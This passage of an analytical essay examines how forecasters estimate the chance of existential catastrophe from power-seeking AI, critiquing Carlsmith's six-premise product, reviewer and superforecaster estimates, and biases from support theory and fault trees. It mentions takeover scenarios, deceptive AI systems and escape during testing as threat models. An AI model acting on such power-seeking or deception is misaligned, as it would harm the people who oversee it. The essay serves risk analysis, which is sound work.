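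Nate Soares made the same complaint in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he agreed that the risk is at least 5% but thought that number was "much too low". His own estimates for three steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and he considered even that too low.

Carlsmith anticipated this criticism. He warns that it may be hard to imagine updating on earlier premises when estimating later ones, and that someone reluctant to give any premise a very high probability will get a lower product as the number of premises grows. Partly for this reason, he wrote the three-premise version. He also restated both versions in positive terms, with probabilities that things will go well at each step, and tried to make all his numbers consistent.

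These precautions are reasonable but fairly weak, as he acknowledges. The positive versions use the complements of the original credences (35% instead of 65%, and so on), so they must give the same answer if he is consistent. The shorter version is a better test. If splitting the argument had lowered his estimate, we would expect six premises to give a lower number than three, but they give a slightly higher one. Still, he wrote the shorter version after getting used to thinking in six premises, so it isn't an independent estimate.

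Byrnes replies that the multiplication itself is valid, and jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have found a real problem, but that the mistakes are treating optional stages as necessary and failing to condition properly. I think he is right. If the conditional probabilities are correct, adding another stage can't make the product wrong. Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way is justified only if people can't produce good conditional probabilities, and one political forecast is little evidence that they can't. Arbital concedes that a low initial estimate of Trump's chances may even have been reasonable.

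In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) defends using the method in practice. Yudkowsky had criticized his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replies that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones, though he admits that imagining those updates is very hard. A separate problem with his first version was that it had so many categories for "other" failures that together they had a 75% chance of preventing success. He still thinks the method is useful because it makes people consider every step. Businesses use it to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and he says it works better than guessing the final rate. But businesses can correct their estimates by counting how many visitors reach each step, which nobody can do for human disempowerment.

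Saying that each probability is conditional on the earlier stages doesn't guarantee that the estimates reflect this. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point about a blogger who used five stages to reach a 2.6% risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The blogger gave ordinary training a 70% chance of producing aligned systems and, if it failed, gave more sophisticated methods a 70% chance of succeeding. But the first failure would be a sign that alignment is harder than he expected. If that lowered the second chance to 50%, the overall risk would rise to 4.3%. He could still defend his 70% by arguing that people would try much harder after the first failure.

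Splitting a forecast into stages can also make catastrophe look too likely. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years, because that sounds modest, which implies a 63% chance of catastrophe within the century. Yet surviving the first fifty years with superintelligent AI would be good evidence that humanity had learned to live with it, so the later years should be safer. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar error in adding up alternatives. If twenty separate routes to catastrophe each have a true probability of 0.5%, someone who estimates each at 1% gets a total of 20% instead of 10%, though every individual estimate looks cautious. Anyone who tries to correct Carlsmith's product by adding a long list of omitted routes could make the same error.

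### What the reviewers' estimates show

Reviewers of Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy gave their own probabilities for the six premises. In one analysis of these estimates, 13 of the 15 pairs of premises had positively correlated probabilities across reviewers. Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give high probabilities to the others.

The analysis used the correlation between reviewers' answers to illustrate the claim that people underestimate how much the premises depend on each other. But a correlation across reviewers doesn't show whether each reviewer conditioned correctly on the earlier premises. Suppose one reviewer is certain that society is competent and another is certain that it is incompetent. On the numbers in the worked example, the first answers 40% and 20% for premises 4 and 5, and the second answers 90% and 60%. Their answers are perfectly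 correlated, yet neither has made a mistake, because both were already certain about society and assuming premise 4 can't change their opinion of it.

Conversely, if every reviewer made the same mistake in moving from premise 4 to premise 5, all their answers to premise 5 would be too low, but the correlation might not change at all. So a correlation across a dozen people's answers is weak evidence that any one of them conditioned badly. It does suggest that the reviewers have general attitudes, such as trust in institutions, that affect their answers to several premises. A person who is unsure which attitude is right needs to update between premises, and could make the mistake then.

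The correlations also matter when we combine reviewers' answers. Averaging the two people's answers premise by premise gives 65% and 40%, which multiply to 26%. If we multiply each person's answers first and then average the results, we get 31%. The first method ignores that the same person is pessimistic about both premises.

The analysis reported a probability of only 0.4% that so many correlations would be positive by chance. This is the probability of getting at most two tails in 15 tosses of a fair coin (121/32,768). But the correlations aren't independent like coin tosses, because each premise appears in five of the 15 pairs and the same few people supply all the answers. For example, if answers to premise 3 have a correlation of 0.8 with answers to premise 4 and also with answers to premise 5, the correlation between premises 4 and 5 must be positive (at least 0.28). A reviewer who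 gives extreme answers on several premises can also make many of the correlations positive.

According to the analysis itself, the correlations aren't independent and the figure deserves almost no trust. It also raises the question of whether the result would have been included if it had pointed the other way.

The result depends heavily on one reviewer, Soares, who gave a single 95% for the steps that Carlsmith divides into premises 4, 5 and 6. The analysis split this into three equal probabilities of about 98%, and split another of his answers similarly between premises 2 and 3. This gave him high values for five premises in a row, which raises the correlations between them. Without him, 10 of the 15 correlations in the published estimates are positive, which is not far from what we would expect by chance.

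A better way to test whether a particular reviewer conditions properly is to ask for more estimates. The reviewer could estimate premises 4 and 5 separately for a competent and an incompetent society, say how likely each society is, and then give a single probability for premise 5 given premise 4. If that probability is lower than the other answers imply, the reviewer hasn't updated enough on premise 4.

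## How much probability the omitted routes carry

Open Philanthropy asked the reviewers of Carlsmith's report for the probability of a catastrophe in which all six premises are true. Most gave roughly the product of their own six probabilities and didn't estimate the probability of catastrophes that fall outside the premises. But Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises, and Lifland gave 30% for the six premises together and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe that AI causes.

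Dividing each addition by the probability that at least one premise is false gives the average chance of catastrophe in those worlds.

| | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| All six premises true | 5.1% | 30% |
| Addition for other routes | 1 to 2 points | 5 to 10 points |
| At least one premise false | 94.9% | 70% |
| Average chance of catastrophe if a premise is false | 1.1% to 2.1% | 7.1% to 14.3% |
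| What the addition covers | Narrow remainder | Broad remainder |

Lifland's average is about seven times Carlsmith's, but this doesn't show that they disagree, because Carlsmith counts only misaligned power-seeking, while Lifland also counts misuse, accidents and wars between obedient systems. Lifland didn't say how much of his 5 to 10 points comes from power-seeking, so that share could be almost anything up to 10 points.

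The averages also cover different mixtures of worlds. Carlsmith and Lifland both give a 35% chance that nobody can feasibly build APS systems by 2070. That is half of the 70% chance Lifland gives that at least one premise fails, but little more than a third of Carlsmith's 94.9%. If Lifland thinks worlds without APS systems are nearly safe, his average for the other worlds where a premise fails is 14% to 29%.

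The two additions are about the same size as a proportion of the product, with Carlsmith's at 20% to 39% of his 5.1% and Lifland's at 17% to 33% of his 30%. But the probability of the omitted routes need not grow in proportion to the product, since someone who thinks alignment is easy will have a small product and may still worry a lot about misuse.

A third reviewer, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall probability of catastrophe at 65%. If omitted routes explained the whole gap, their average chance of causing catastrophe would be 38% in worlds where a premise fails. He also raised the concern that multiplying many stages gives too low an answer, so the gap may reflect his distrust of the product rather than an estimate of the omitted routes' probability.

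### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

Another approach is to suppose that AI has caused an existential catastrophe and ask how it happened. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett put this question to 135 researchers, most of them at organizations working on AI safety and governance, and received 75 replies (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The respondents gave probabilities for five scenarios and for "other scenarios". The last column shows where each scenario would probably count under Carlsmith's premises.

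| Scenario | What happens | Where it would count |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Mostly the product |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and people lose control | Mostly the product |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | Unclear |
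| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic | Broad remainder |
| Misuse | People intentionally use AI to cause the catastrophe outside such a war | Broad remainder |

The first scenario takes its name from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the next two come from an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, yet 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. The middle half of the answers for the Superintelligence scenario ranged from 5% to 20%. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

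The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three scenarios, which leaves about half for war, misuse and everything else. If Carlsmith's 5.1% covers exactly those three scenarios and they make up half of the risk, the broad remainder would also be 5.1 percentage points. That would mean an average chance of catastrophe of about 5% in worlds where a premise fails. Lifland's addition is a smaller share of the risk, at 14% to 25% of his total rather than half.

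This calculation is rough because the survey's scenarios don't match the premises. A hostile system that escapes from a test might fit the Superintelligence scenario but not be counted in the product, and some respondents used "other" for variations on the takeover scenarios. The survey had no 2070 deadline, and it took place before Carlsmith published his report, so it is evidence only of what this group thought in 2020.

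Surveys that ask only for the total probability of AI catastrophe can't show how much of it comes from the omitted routes. In a large survey by AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher appeared to give a 5% to 10% chance of human extinction from human-level AI. Someone could reach such a figure by worrying only about power-seeking systems, or only about engineered pandemics.

### The superforecasters' two totals

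In principle, we could estimate the remainder by asking people for their probabilities of the premises and separately for a total. The forecasting company Good Judgment collected both from superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. In September 2022, 21 of them answered alone. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined in, and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

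| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Practical PS-alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
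| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters and Carlsmith nearly agree about the first four premises taken together. Their probabilities multiply to about 10% and his to 13.5%. They disagree much more about whether a trillion dollars of damage would lead to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives this a 38% chance, and the superforecasters' final medians imply 2%.

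In May 2023, the superforecasters' stated total probability was about five times the product of their probabilities for the six premises. If the omitted routes explained the whole difference, the superforecasters would be assigning them 0.8 percentage points, slightly less than Carlsmith did. But there are other possible explanations for the difference.

One explanation is purely mathematical. Multiplying a group's median probabilities for each premise can give a different result from the median of its members' own totals. Suppose Anna gives two premises 20% and 90%, Ben gives them 90% and 20%, and Carla gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and 20% of 20% is 4%. But multiplying each person's own probabilities gives totals of 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%. The product of the medians can also be higher than the median total. In September 2022, the superforecasters'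 product was about three times their median total.

The product could also be too low because it is hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true. The survey asked forecasters whether their product differed from the total they would have given directly, and this question may have led some of them to change their estimates.

Some forecasters may have understood the questions differently. In the first round, one gave premise 6 a probability of 10%, assuming the other five were true, but gave a total of 15%. If the total covers only scenarios that satisfy all six premises, it can't exceed 10%, because all six can't be more probable than the sixth is given the other five. Multiplying this forecaster's answers for the premises gives 0.4%. The forecaster may not have taken the earlier premises as given, or may have included other ways for AI to cause a catastrophe in the total. Only in the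 second case is the difference evidence about the omitted routes.

The superforecasters' answers to a separate question show how much the wording matters. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that loss of control over it leads to existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply 2.4%, more than twice their total for Carlsmith's premises. The question doesn't require a trillion dollars of damage or strong incentives, so it may include some omitted routes. But it also allows 130 more years, and AGI isn't the same as an APS system, which they thought twice as likely as AGI to be feasible by 2070.

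Carlsmith writes that the results moved him only somewhat towards lower numbers. The written arguments he had read didn't persuade him much, and he was unsure how far to trust the superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He considers premise 6 largely a matter of ethics, so he sees less reason to defer to them on it.

The superforecasters also differ from Carlsmith on which premise is likely to fail first, and so on the kinds of world in which the omitted routes would occur. Their May 2023 medians imply a 31% chance that premise 4 fails first, compared with 7% for Carlsmith. In worlds where it does, alignment is hard but misaligned systems do limited damage. So even if the superforecasters and Carlsmith agreed about how dangerous each kind of world is, they would assign different probabilities to the omitted routes.

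### Why people undervalue what a list leaves out

All these estimates depend on people's ability to judge possibilities that nobody has described to them in detail. Psychologists have studied this ability with ordinary machines. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people why a car might fail to start. The full tree had seven main branches:

- insufficient battery charge
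- a defective starting system
- a defective ignition system
- a defective fuel system
- other engine problems
- mischief or vandalism
- all other problems

One group of experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch of a fault tree. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. The cases from the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems". If those branches would have received 40 cases, for example, "all other problems" should have gained 40. Both students and mechanics added too few, even though the mechanics knew about the missing causes, such as ignition faults. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more total weight when it was split into two.

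Russo and Kolzow, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the missing cases. The main one was that people didn't think of the causes the tree left out. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to made the problem worse. Trust that the tree's designer had included everything important didn't explain the effect.

Doctors behave similarly. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, before "none of the above". All of them knew that their answers should add up to 100%. On average, doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave 69% to the three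 extra diagnoses and "none of the above" combined, which cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

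P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s stands for support. Naming the parts of a hypothesis usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more noticeable. Suppose two named diagnoses have a support of 4 each and "none of the above" also has 4. The unnamed diagnoses get 4/12, or 33%. If naming them raises their combined support to 8, they get 8/16, or 50%, although the doctors have learned nothing new about the patient.

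Carlsmith's extra one or two percentage points are his estimate for a "none of the above" category. He describes the six premises over many pages but mentions the other power-seeking routes only briefly, with three examples in a footnote, so these experiments give some reason to think his addition is too small. If the bias were as large as among the Stanford doctors, whose estimate rose from 50% to 69%, one or two points would become 1.4 or 2.8. But the size of the bias varies from task toask, so the experiments are better evidence that the addition is too small than of how much larger it should be.

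The way Clarke, Carlier and Schuett divided their scenarios may have had a similar effect. Their list contained three scenarios in which AI systems take or gain influence, one of war and one of misuse. If it had combined those three into one takeover scenario and separated engineered pandemics from coups, the respondents might have given takeover less than 50%.

### Why a longer list can make the total too high

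Trying to fix this by describing the omitted routes in more detail can produce the opposite mistake. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University about a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
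| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. Each physician thought about one described outcome and gave too little weight to the undescribed alternatives. When some medical students instead estimated the chance that the patient would survive the stay and others the chance that he would die during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. With only two outcomes, the alternative to each was a single outcome rather than several.

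Support theory predicts that two complementary probability judgments will add up to 100%, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below 100%. Asking for the probability of catastrophe and then for the probability of no catastrophe therefore can't guarantee that either answer is sound.

The danger is greater for AI estimates than it was for the physicians' because the error is harder to notice. A total of 164% is clearly wrong, but a total of 10% for ten omitted routes judged separately looks plausible. If those judgments were inflated as much as the physicians' were, the correct total would be about 6%.

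The same bias could affect the six premises. A detailed story about a deceptive AI system may make premise 3 seem more probable, while the many ways a company might catch the deception remain a vague alternative. The bias can therefore make the product of the premises too high and the allowance for other routes too low, so support theory gives reasons both to lower Carlsmith's estimate and to raise it.

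Redelmeier and colleagues say there is no simple way to eliminate the effect, but they recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. For AI, that would mean describing the ways things could go well in as much detail as the ways they could go badly, then asking people to divide 100 points among all of them. The probabilities would then add up to 100%, but they would still depend on how finely the list was divided, so it is worth trying several versions.

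### What nuclear engineers do about missing accidents

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with incomplete lists. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry began using probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Analysts list sequences of failures that could cause an accident and estimate how often each would occur, so the result covers only the sequences they listed.

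Analysts who know they have left something out, such as fires or earthquakes, can study it separately or use pessimistic assumptions to estimate an upper limit on the risk it adds. They can't do this for an accident nobody has imagined. Because the calculated risk leaves out such accidents, regulators also require safety margins and several layers of protection, including a containment building that can limit the release of radiation from many kinds of accident.

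For AI, people can estimate the risk from known omissions, such as an escape during testing, one at a time. Adding a percentage point for routes nobody has thought of is a guess, and it may be more useful to ask whether protections would work against several causes of catastrophe. Nuclear engineers can use records of equipment failures and smaller accidents to find gaps in their lists of possible accidents. An AI incident can also reveal a missing route, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that route would end in an existential catastrophe.

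### Estimating the chance of reaching safety

Lifland suggested asking how likely the world is to reach a "win condition" with AI, not only how likely it is to avoid a catastrophe. Players of strategy board games use the term for a position from which they are fairly confident of winning, even though the game isn't over.

The final goal he describes is a world where aligned APS systems make the future very good and there is almost no chance that anyone will create misaligned ones that ruin it. Before that, the world might reach a fairly stable intermediate state. For example, the main developers might agree to slow down, use aligned AI systems that aren't APS systems to watch for dangerous ones, and do a lot of alignment research.

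He thinks the usual framing produces estimates that are too low, because people struggle to properly account for how many developers have to act safely. If a safe state is hard to reach, very high probabilities for some of Carlsmith's premises might be reasonable, even though they sound overconfident.

Carlsmith objected that estimating the chance of a nearly optimal future was too broad a task. Lifland agreed that risks unrelated to AI were outside the project's scope. But he replied that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states of the world are stable enough to prevent them, and that this is a separate question from whether those states are optimal. This answers much of the objection, since a world can be safe from AI takeover and still be unjust or disappointing.

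A safe-state estimate can also provide an upper limit on the risk, which the six premises can't. Suppose a reader gives these probabilities for 2070:

| State of the world in 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody has been able to build APS systems | 35% |
| APS systems are feasible, and the world is safe from takeover by them | 50% |
| APS systems are feasible, and the world isn't safe from such a takeover | 15% |

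If the safe state really is safe, every takeover by APS systems falls in the last row, so the probability of such a takeover is at most 15%. Someone who also accepted Carlsmith's 5.1% would put that probability between 5.1% and 15%. The difference between the two figures includes takeovers by omitted routes, but it also includes worlds that are still in danger in 2070 and haven't suffered a catastrophe, so it isn't an estimate of the remainder. A limit on the broad remainder would need a stricter definition of safety that also covers misuse, war and AI systems that aren't APS systems.

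The estimate also depends on how the reader reaches the 50%. Multiplying the probabilities of many conditions for safety could make that figure too low, as it could with Soares's list of things that have to go right.

Cappelen and Goldstein's *AI Survival Stories* also starts from survival, but uses a simpler argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper classifies the most likely ways for humanity to survive. Because the second premise doesn't mention incentives, deployment or power-seeking, it covers several routes that Carlsmith's premises omit, such as the escape of a system nobody wanted to use. But a world in which AI never becomes extremely powerful counts as a survival story only if nothing else goes wrong, and a weak AI system could still cause a catastrophe by giving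 a false warning of a nuclear attack.
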